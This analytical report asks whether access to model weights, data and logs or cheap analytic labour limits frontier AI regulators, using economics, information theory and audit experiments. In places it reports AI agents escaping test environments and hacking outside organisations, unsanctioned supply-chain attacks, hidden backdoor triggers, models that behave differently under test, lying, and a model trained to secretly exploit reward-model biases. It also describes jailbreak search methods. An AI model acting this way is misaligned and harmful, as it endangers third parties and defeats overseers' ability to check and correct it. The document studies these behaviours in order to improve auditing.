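# Access to model weights, data and internal results as the main limit on AI regulators

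## What a regulator of frontier AI can and cannot see

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train and test these models and decide when to release them. Several governments have set up public bodies to check whether the models are safe. These bodies need access, which means being able to use or inspect something a developer holds, such as a model, a dataset or a log. They also need analytic labour, which is the work of reading, testing and reasoning about information, whether people or AI systems do it. AI tools are making that labour cheap. This should soon let regulators see far more than they do now if a shortage of labour was what held them back, but it will change little if the obstacle was a shortage of access.

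### The public bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that offer general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe. Developers have supplied it with information since 2025. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information, request access to a model for testing and impose fines, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

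Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator, but it does the technical work that a British regulator would otherwise have to do. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which uses the institute's original name, gave it three jobs: evaluating models, doing safety research and passing information between companies and governments. The paper also ruled out any responsibility for release decisions. AISI tests frontier models before release because developers let it, and it has no legal power to make them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

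The American federal counterpart is CAISSI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as a contact point for industry that works through voluntary agreements. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general. The center is very small, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government and passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the requirements of all three under transparency, safety frameworks (a company's written plan for handling severe risks) and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January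 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but the public will have no right to see the report, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains.

### Four levels of access

"Access" can mean very different things, and a developer that says it gave an auditor access may have given very little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into levels, partly by borrowing terms from software testing.

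An auditor with **black-box access** can only send a model inputs and study its outputs, as any chatbot user can. This is enough for a lot of useful testing. For example, AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on the software that other software relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A tester can count such attacks by watching what the model does.

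**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose an auditor is looking for a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and two versions of the prompt both produce a refusal. If the probabilities show that the second version raised the chance of a forbidden answer from 1% to 2%, the auditor knows which way to keep editing.

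**White-box access** is full access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and to its internal activity, along with the ability to train it further. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. An auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user has let slip that they are conservative or liberal. From outside, the auditor can only collect pairs of answers and look for differences. From inside, the auditor can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and see whether it can tell the two kinds of user apart. If it can't, that is better evidence that the model will not pander on this point than any pile of sample answers. (The authors add that such methods are still imperfect.)

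**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how a model was made and used: code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. For example, researchers who audited widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including content related to child abuse, that earlier checks had missed.

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three levels, so someone could hold a model's weights without knowing what text it was trained on, or have all of its documentation without being able to run it.

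An auditor can do white-box work without the developer handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any white-box analysis on the developer's own servers but cannot copy the weights. This weakens the objection that deep access necessarily risks theft, although they say that designing such a service to be both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

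### What developers keep to themselves

Regulators usually lack five things. For each of them some questions stay open without it, and others do not need it at all.

| What is missing | A question that stays open without it | A question that outsiders can settle anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Would a dangerous ability return if someone trained the model a little further? | Does the released model do a particular harmful thing in a test? |
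| Training data | Did the developer leave a certain copyrighted book out? | Does the model print passages of that book on request? |
| Unreleased checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) | What can the strongest model inside the company do? | Is the newest public model more capable than the last one? |
| Internal evaluations (a developer's tests of its own models) | Did the developer know of a danger before release? | Does a published score hold up when someone else runs the same public test? |
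| Incident logs (records of what models did when something went wrong) | How often have agents broken out of a test environment without anyone outside noticing? | Did an agent break into an organisation that has itself detected the intrusion? |

The entries for weights reflect the fact that a tester who gets a model to misbehave has shown that it can, while one who tries and fails has shown much less. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, and Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Dormant abilities are especially hard to rule out this way. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but in several experiments that the paper reviews, further training on a small number of examples brought them back. An auditor who can do that training can look for these abilities directly.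 Some companies sell further training as a service, which lets outsiders do part of this on the company's terms.

Access to training data helps a regulator assess test scores as well as copyright claims. If a model prints a long passage of a book word for word, the book or a copy of the passage was almost certainly in the data. If it prints nothing, the book may still have been in the data, because the model may not have memorised it or a filter may be blocking the output. Similarly, if the questions of a public test have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory, and a tester who cannot see the data has trouble telling whether it does.

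Auditors can also use an unreleased checkpoint to check claims about a released model. When a developer says it has fixed a flaw, an auditor with the old and new weights can check whether the fix addressed the cause or only changed the answers people were likely to test. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies weak controls on unreleased models that companies use internally as one of ten gaps in British oversight.

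In 2023 the UK government wrote that most testing of advanced AI took place inside the top companies and that no outsider could verify the results. The lack of independent verification was still a concern for the House of Commons science committee in September 2026, when its chair asked ministers how confident they were that developers test their models well enough before release.

Incident logs became an issue for regulators in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies published documents about what had happened, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.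 The incidents were already public, but the office had to ask the companies for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor their models.

The list describes closed models. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the top line of the table largely doesn't apply to those models.

### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input that limits a result. Adding more of the other inputs helps little until there is more of that one. For example, a bakery might have one oven that bakes 20 loaves an hour and four bakers who can each shape 20 loaves an hour. It can sell only 20 loaves an hour, and a second oven would double that, but a fifth baker would add nothing. With five ovens, the bakery could bake 100 loaves an hour but its four bakers could shape only 80, so only another baker would raise output. The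 argument about AI relies on two features of this idea. The binding constraint can change as one input gets cheaper. It also depends on the product, since a bakery short of ovens can still sell as many sandwiches as its staff can make.

Labour is the input that has become cheaper for regulators. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the UK minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that frontier models can increasingly use digital tools and finish long, complex tasks with little or no human help once someone has set the task. AISI's tests found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or about twelvefold in a year and a half, and that the newest models were well above that trend. Reading company filings is a different job, but both involve spending hours searching code and records for the one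 thing that does not fit, so the ability probably carries over to a large extent.

A regulator that uses AI analysts has to check their work. In the incidents of that summer, which included one at AISI itself, agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. A regulator that wants the best analysts will also have to use products of companies it oversees.

### Two positions

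One side holds that analysis cannot replace missing facts. A thousand AI analysts could understand a company's account of an incident very well and still not have the log, and the company chooses what goes into the account. Felix Moses observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that the disclosures developers must now make are mostly documents they write about themselves. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California's SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Outside testing has a similar weakness, because a developer that knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

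The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best example for the view that access is the main limit, because its case separates access from technical skill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, says AISI has world-class technical capacity but still depends on companies' cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. Its staff were as skilled during those days as before, but their skill could not make up for the lack of access to the models.

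The other side holds that most of the information already available goes unread because regulators lack the staff to read it. California requires standardised safety frameworks and incident reports, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as a bet that disclosure can build the information base for later policy. That only works if someone reads the filings, compares them and notices what has changed since last year. The offices that would do this are short of people. The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even testers with access ration their effort. AISI has released a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimate is good enough, so that computing power goes where the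 uncertainty is greatest.

Labour can also sometimes substitute for access. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from people who could not see the internals of either. They developed the attacks on an open model, whose weights they could study freely, and then found that the attacks worked on the closed ones. More open models and inexpensive analysts should lead to more results like this.

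The staffing figures show that regulators have too few people for their task, but they don't show that the unread documents contain the answers. A fairer test would be to give a regulator ten times as much analytic labour and no new information. If labour is the main limit, the regulator should make many new findings and keep making them for some time. If access is the main limit, there should be a short burst of findings as the backlog clears, then very few until a developer discloses more information.

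## Theory: what analysis can and cannot add to fixed information

The two positions differ over how access and labour combine, and economists have standard formulas for questions of that kind. Let Q stand for the quality of a regulator's oversight, A for its access and L for its analytic labour, in units such that one unit of each gives a quality of 1. If the two inputs are perfect complements, like the ovens and bakers in the earlier example, then

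Q = min(A, L)

and quality equals the smaller of the two. A regulator that starts with one unit of each and then gets ten times the labour still has a quality of 1. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) comes close to this view. It argues that the character of an AI investigation depends first on what the investigator can reach, and that an outside regulator typically has only black-box access unless the company holding the model cooperates.

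Most pairs of inputs are more flexible than that. A formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) allows one input to make up for some of the other:

Q = (½A^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and the weights are equal for simplicity. As σ approaches 0, the formula becomes min(A, L). In the table, access stays at one unit while labour increases.

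| Elasticity σ | Quality with L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, quality has a ceiling that only more access can raise. With σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour raises quality by about 80% and the next by only 9%. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole economy and has the same property. When tasks are complements, even infinite output of one task leaves total production finite. The paper calls the tasks that limit total production "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. A regulator's weak link could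 therefore be a third input besides labour and access, such as an official with the authority to decide how much risk is too much.

### Finding the binding constraint

As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts it, whether an input can be a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are. This is difficult to measure, even with good data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do it for AI research, where the two inputs are computing power and researchers. They collected figures for four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 and looked at how the companies' mix of the two changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that the inputs replace each other easily. Then they redefined one input. Instead of raw computing power, they counted how many experiments near the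 scale of the largest models it could pay for, and the estimate fell to about zero. The companies and years were the same, but the conclusion was the opposite. (They had only 27 observations and warn that some of the data are rough.)

How well analysis can replace access also depends on how access is measured. Good analysis can probably make up for a lot of missing pages, but access is much harder to replace if it means the number of questions about a model that a regulator's pages can settle. There may not be a single σ for all of oversight. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured such trade-offs directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and doubt that they follow clean formulas.

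A regulator can look for its binding constraint without knowing the whole formula. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) deals with a similar problem in poor countries, whose governments cannot fix everything at once. It defines the most binding constraint as the one whose relaxation brings the largest direct benefit. For a regulator with one unit of access and ten of labour, if σ is 0.5, another unit of access adds about 1.5 to quality and another unit of labour about 0.02, so access is clearly binding. If σ is 2, another unit of access adds about 0.9 and another unit of labour about 0.33. Access still adds more per unit, but labour may be better value if it costs a tenth as much.

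Hausmann and colleagues also warn against simply removing the biggest obstacle. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but abolishing those taxes will do almost nothing for growth if nobody wants to invest. Similarly, weights are among the things developers guard most closely, but a regulator that wants to know how often agents have broken out of their test environments would learn much more from the incident logs than from the weights.

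Giving a regulator more access can even do harm if it still has too few staff. Von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex information. An understaffed office may therefore find less after receiving a million pages than it did before. AI analysts are a good remedy for this, but they help much less against a second tactic von Knebel describes, in which companies share only selected evidence.

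### What one passed test is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a particular safety test with probability 0.3 and a safe one with probability 0.9, and the developer can run independent versions of the test.

Suppose a regulator names one test in advance and gives it to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. If 30 of the dangerous models and 810 of the safe ones pass, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 30 out of 840, or 3.6%.

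Now suppose the developer runs five tests and shows the regulator only one that the model passed. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so the developer can show a pass for about 83 of the 100 dangerous models and nearly all of the 900 safe ones. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 83 out of 983, or 8.5%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the regulator saw anything.

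If the regulator sees all five results, the answer depends on how many are passes:

| Passes out of five | Chance that the model is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 0 | 99.95% |

The one passing result that the developer showed is consistent with every row of this table except the last. The regulator therefore cannot tell from it whether the model is one of the safest it will ever see or almost certainly dangerous.

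Suppose the regulator blocks every model whose chance of being dangerous is above 20%. If it sees all five results, it blocks models with two passes or fewer, which catches 84 of the 100 dangerous models and wrongly stops about 8 of the 900 safe ones. If developers show only one passing result, the regulator can block only the models with no passes, which catches 17 of the dangerous ones.

Analysis can correct for selective reporting. A reader who takes the reported pass at face value arrives at 3.6%, while an analyst who knows that the developer ran five tests and chose one to report arrives at 8.5%. Analysis can't go beyond this correction, because nobody can work out the results of the other four tests from the one pass.

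Cheap labour also helps the developer, who can run many tests and report only one that passed. If the developer selects that pass from ten tests, the chance of danger is still 9.7%. If it selects from twenty, the chance is almost exactly 10%, the same as with no report. As AI makes tests cheaper to run, a single reported pass will be increasingly weak evidence unless the regulator also knows how many tests the developer ran. Medicine has long had this problem with unpublished drug trials.

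### The data-processing inequality and Blackwell's ordering

Information theory has a general version of this result. Its basic quantity, mutual information, is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. The data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) discuss in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, is

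I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here Y is whether the model is dangerous, X is the developer's report, and t is any processing of the report, even by a thousand AI analysts. The result cannot contain more information about the danger than the report did.

In the example, the regulator starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Seeing all five results would remove 0.36 bits on average. A policy of showing one success removes 0.06 bits, and no processing can raise that figure. If an analyst combines the report with other evidence, such as news stories or the regulator's own tests, X has to include everything the regulator holds, and the inequality applies to the whole collection.

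The statistician David Blackwell reached a related result about decisions. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) treats any source of evidence as an "experiment" and calls one experiment at least as informative as another if it allows results at least as good in every possible decision, however serious each kind of mistake is. This holds if someone with the results of the first experiment could simulate the second, using coin tosses if needed, without knowing the truth. Anyone with all five test results can produce the developer's report by picking out a pass, but nobody can produce the full results from the report alone. The full results are therefore at least as useful as the report to every regulator, however cautious or permissive.

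Blackwell proved in 1951 that the two ways of comparing experiments agree when there are only two possible truths, such as "dangerous" and "safe". *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) treats the comparison more generally. The 1951 paper also shows that adding the same independent evidence to both experiments does not reverse their ranking. If AI analysts gather useful public evidence about a model, a regulator who has that evidence and the full results is still at least as well off as one who has that evidence and only the results the developer selected.

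Many sources cannot be ranked, because which one is more useful depends on when the regulator would act. Suppose a regulator can see either the result of a single test it named in advance or the developer's best result from five tests. A regulator that blocks models above a 20% chance of danger should prefer the single test. A failure raises the chance to 44%, so the regulator would block 70 of the 100 dangerous models, though also 90 safe ones. A regulator that acts only above 50% would never block a model because of that test. It would do better with the best of five, because a developer that cannot show even one pass almost certainly has a dangerous model.

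Any formula that treats access as a single number A has a problem, because black-box, grey-box and white-box access form a ranking but outside-the-box access does not fit into it. Whether a regulator should prefer the weights or the incident logs depends on what it has to decide.

### Getting more out of the same data

The data-processing inequality limits what analysis can extract from the data, but most regulators are probably nowhere near that limit. Standard information theory assumes an analyst with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard sense, it contains as much information as the plain text because such an analyst could decode it, but it is nearly worthless to everyone else until someone breaks the code.

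They therefore propose a different measure, based on the best predictions an analyst can make with the methods it has. By this measure, processing can create usable information, as decoding the message does. But if the data are statistically independent of the answer, usable information is zero for every analyst.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows both what analysis can add to fixed information and what it cannot. The researchers took a row of 32 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and changed it four times by a fixed rule in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. A language model then had to predict the final row from the starting row, with some of the starting cells hidden. It learned to do this, apparently by considering every possible set of hidden values and dropping the ones that did not fit as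 the final row appeared. The computing power this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. With enough of it, the model's remaining uncertainty fell to one bit per hidden cell, exactly the amount of information the researchers had withheld, but no lower.

The value of cheap labour to a regulator depends on how much information in its files nobody has yet extracted. A ten-page summary that a developer wrote for the regulator probably holds little that a careful expert would miss. A year of raw agent logs could hold a great deal, and no human team could read them all. Cheap labour therefore makes raw records more valuable relative to summaries, and it may well increase regulators' demand for access rather than replace the need for it. It also weakens one practical argument against requesting raw records, that the office would never get through them.

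### Asking new questions

Analysts can also collect new data. A regulator with black-box access can send a model new prompts, and every answer is evidence that was not in the files. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because each answer adds to X.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that a tester who draws prompts at random needs about ln(1/η)/ε of them to see a dangerous behaviour at least once, where ε is the fraction of test prompts in which it appears and η is the chance of missing it that the tester accepts. For 95% confidence, this is about 3/ε, so a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 prompts takes about 3,000 prompts to find, and one that appears once in a million takes about 3 million. People could write and grade 3,000 prompts, but 3 million would realistically require AI.

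A good tester can find failures much faster than random testing can. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Random test drives might take years to reveal the problem, but a tester who thinks of snow can find it in an afternoon. AI analysts that can think up thousands of such conditions improve oversight, and they need no new access beyond permission to run the tests.

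In some cases, no amount of ingenuity helps the tester. Srivastava considers a model that misbehaves only on trigger inputs scattered as if at random among all possible inputs. Every new prompt has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the tester has learned from earlier ones. If the trigger relies on cryptography, a tester with realistic computing power and no key cannot tell the dangerous model from a safe one. These are worst cases. Clever testing usually works because ordinary flaws tend to cluster around recognisable topics. But a model that can distinguish tests from real use comes closer to the worst case, because it rarely misbehaves on the prompts that testers send.

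Access to the inside of the model changes how many samples a tester needs. Srivastava derives a sufficient number for a tester who can detect the trigger in the model's internal activity and also draw on records of real-world use. With a perfect detection tool, about 39,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however rare the trigger is in test prompts. This requires white-box access to the model and outside-the-box access to the usage records. The number rises quickly without a reliable detector, so this kind of access is of little use without a lot of skilled labour.

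A regulator can also query only the models it has access to. Three million prompts to a public chatbot provide no direct information about a stronger model that the company uses internally, or about what an agent did last March.

### When silence gives a developer away

A regulator can also learn from what a developer chooses not to show. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that such inferences can, under certain conditions, force full disclosure. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a salesman with a chart on which one furnace has the lowest lifetime cost. A sensible buyer will wonder about the charts the salesman did not show.

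The five tests can illustrate this argument, which economists call unravelling. Suppose the regulator knows that every developer has run all five, and that developers can keep their results secret or publish them at no cost, but cannot forge them. If everyone stays silent, the regulator has to put every model's chance of being dangerous at 10%. A developer with five passes publishes, because that brings its figure down to 0.05%. The silent developers now have four passes or fewer, and their average chance of having a dangerous model is 21%. Those with four passes do not want to be grouped with the rest, so they publish too. The average among the remaining developers rises to 57%, which leads those with three passes to publish. It then rises to 92%, at which point even a developer with two passes looks better if it publishes. In the end only the developers with no passes stay silent, so the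 regulator knows that a silent developer has passed none of the tests.

If the argument worked in practice, regulators could obtain test results with few legal powers, just by being suspicious enough. But it depends on each of its assumptions, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) identified a particularly weak one, that the audience knows whether the evidence exists.

Suppose that four in five developers have run the tests and the rest have run none, and that the regulator cannot tell which is which. A silent developer may then have nothing to report. Developers with three or more passes still publish. Those with two or fewer stay silent and can't be told apart from the honest developers that never tested, so the regulator has to put all of them at about 32%. Under full unravelling, the regulator would have put a developer whose model failed every test at 99.95%, so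 a modest doubt about whether the results exist protects that developer very well.

A company may also withhold information because releasing it would hurt its earnings. Dye's paper leaves this case out because the motive for silence is obvious, and considers only information whose release would not change a company's future earnings. Much of what AI regulators want would change them. A developer that refuses to hand over weights or training data may be hiding a danger or protecting its most valuable assets from theft and competitors, and the refusal alone does not show which.

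Cheap AI labour mostly helps the regulator in this argument. Unravelling requires a reader who notices what is missing, and an office that can compare every filing with all the earlier ones will notice when a test from last year's report is missing from this year's. Cheap testing also makes it harder for a developer to claim that it never ran the tests. If the regulator becomes 99% sure that the results exist, a developer with two passes will publish, and the figure for those that remain silent rises from 32% to about 85%. But a developer that can run hundreds of tests has more successes to choose from, and a regulator that doesn't know the total again sees only a single selected pass.

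Suspicion must also have consequences for the developer. If a regulator is 85% sure that a silent company is hiding a problem but can neither delay a release nor warn the public, the company has little reason to disclose what it knows. If the regulator can do either, it might learn a surprising amount with very little access, just a reliable list of the tests the developer has run, even without the results.

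## Experiments that vary an auditor's access, data and computing power

In a real audit, nobody knows what the auditor missed, so researchers plant a flaw in a model, or collect answers they know to be false, and check which auditors find them. If the auditors differ only in their resources, the results show how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another, which theory alone can't determine.

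### Level curves

Goyal and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment of this kind. Their auditor is a small neural network, called a detector, that they trained separately for each audit task. They varied its access, data and compute. Access is which parts of the audited model the detector can use: only the output, then also the scores or probabilities behind the output, then also the hidden layers (the steps of the calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or example replies the detector gets. Compute is the number of adjustable parameters in the detector, which limits how complicated a pattern it can learn.

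The researchers trained a detector for every combination of access, data and computing power, 64 times each to separate real effects from luck, and plotted the results. Lines on the plots join combinations that did equally well, as contour lines on a map join places at the same height. If a line runs from "much data, little access" to "little data, much access", an auditor can trade one for the other. If it runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't improve the detector.

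This method works only in a laboratory, because the researchers need every level of access and all the right answers to draw the curves. The curves show the minimum that an auditor could achieve with given resources, since a better detector might achieve more.

| | Fairness | Falsified answers | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer return the model's real answer to this query? | Is this reply a lie? |
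| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Compute (detector parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

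### Fairness and falsified answers

In the fairness task, the detector estimates a gap, such as the difference between the shares of men and women whose loan applications a model would approve. Larger detectors cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, where 0.10 is ten percentage points. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the detector was large enough to use them. Seeing inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

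This is about what one would expect, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. The auditor needs only those outputs to measure it, and the difficulty is getting enough of them. With four queries, two per group, each group's estimated approval rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

In the task on falsified answers, the auditor asks about one case and the developer sends back the model's result for a different one. To make the substitute hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues looked at cases where the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and chose the one most similar to the case the auditor had asked about.

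The AUROC of a detector given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50 however much data and compute it had, so access was the binding constraint at that level. Adding the model's numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, to about 0.69. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the detector had extensive access to the model's internal layers.

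The access the auditor needed depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a variant where the researchers chose the substitute by similarity alone, a detector given the model's score caught nearly every substitution. These substitutes tended to lie close to the dividing line between yes and no, so their scores were unusually near zero.

The experiment probably understates how much real white-box access would help an auditor. The detector received only the hidden layers that the developer reported, which came from the substitute. An auditor who had the deployed model's weights could run that model on the original case and compare the answers, without any detector.

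### Lies

The lie-detection task uses large language models and is the closest of the three to what a regulator of frontier AI would want to do. The models' replies come from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. A user asks the model whether a statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The detector gets the question and the reply but not the instruction.

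Detectors given only the text of the replies reached an average AUROC of 0.86 with 3,000 replies. Detectors also given the word probabilities reached the same score with about 800 replies (interpolating between the published results). The next table compares detectors given the text and word probabilities, in the first column, with detectors also given one hidden layer.

| Model | 3,000 replies, no hidden layer | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, one hidden layer |
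| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, access to one hidden layer improved results more than a thirtyfold increase in data, and the best results needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

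The averages hide large differences between models. Access to the hidden layer helps much more than the extra data on Qwen, the two help equally on Gemma, and the extra data helps more on Mistral. Goyal and colleagues warn that a rule about access based on one model may be wrong for another.

All these scores are for the kind of lie the detector was trained on. The researchers also tested the same detectors on other kinds. In one, the model denies knowing the answer to a question after the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different option in a multiple-choice question from the one it normally gives. With all the training data and full access to the hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. On the multiple-choice lies it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data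 made detectors with hidden-layer access slightly worse on the new kinds of lie, although it kept improving their scores on the kind used in training.

A plausible explanation is that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The detectors were not given the instruction, but the model had processed it, which left traces in the hidden layers. If so, some of the advantage of internal access in the table comes from a clue that would not exist if a model deceived its users without being told to.

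The experiment is a poor guide to what AI analysts can do. Two of the three tasks use classifiers with five inputs and 56 hidden units. "Compute" means the size of the detector, and a larger detector can recognise a more complicated pattern but cannot form a hypothesis, choose its next question or look anything up. Nearly every lie in the main test is, like the Bishkek example, a wrong answer to a factual question, so an AI analyst with an encyclopedia could catch most of them from the text alone. The detector saw little more than a compressed count of the words. The finding that compute adds little therefore doesn't apply to analytic labour. But an encyclopedia would not help when a model misreports what it knows or can do, and a safety regulator should worry most about those lies.

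### A game with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors who could think for themselves. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, which a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers trained a model to do this systematically and to conceal it. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To succeed, an auditor had to find the single motive behind these habits, which was to get high scores from reward models.

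Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams played the game without knowing the answer, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This result fits the view that access is the main limit, but it is weak evidence because only one team lacked deep access, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because they were provided together.

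People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can change the agents' tools and measure the difference. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something readable. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early ideas. When the company ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

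The pooled agents had the same access as the single one, so the whole gain came from extra labour. It is still smaller than it could have been. If runs succeed independently 13% of the time, just four of them have a 43% chance of including a right answer. Either the agents tend to fail in the same way, or the pooling step often cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones. (Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so both rates may be flattering.)

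Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. Later work suggests that better interpretability tools can partly replace the data. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models. The first describes another model's internal activity in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. A paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, and could find it without the training data. They succeeded in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents that could only chat almost never succeeded, and neither did agents with sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits internal activity into separate features.

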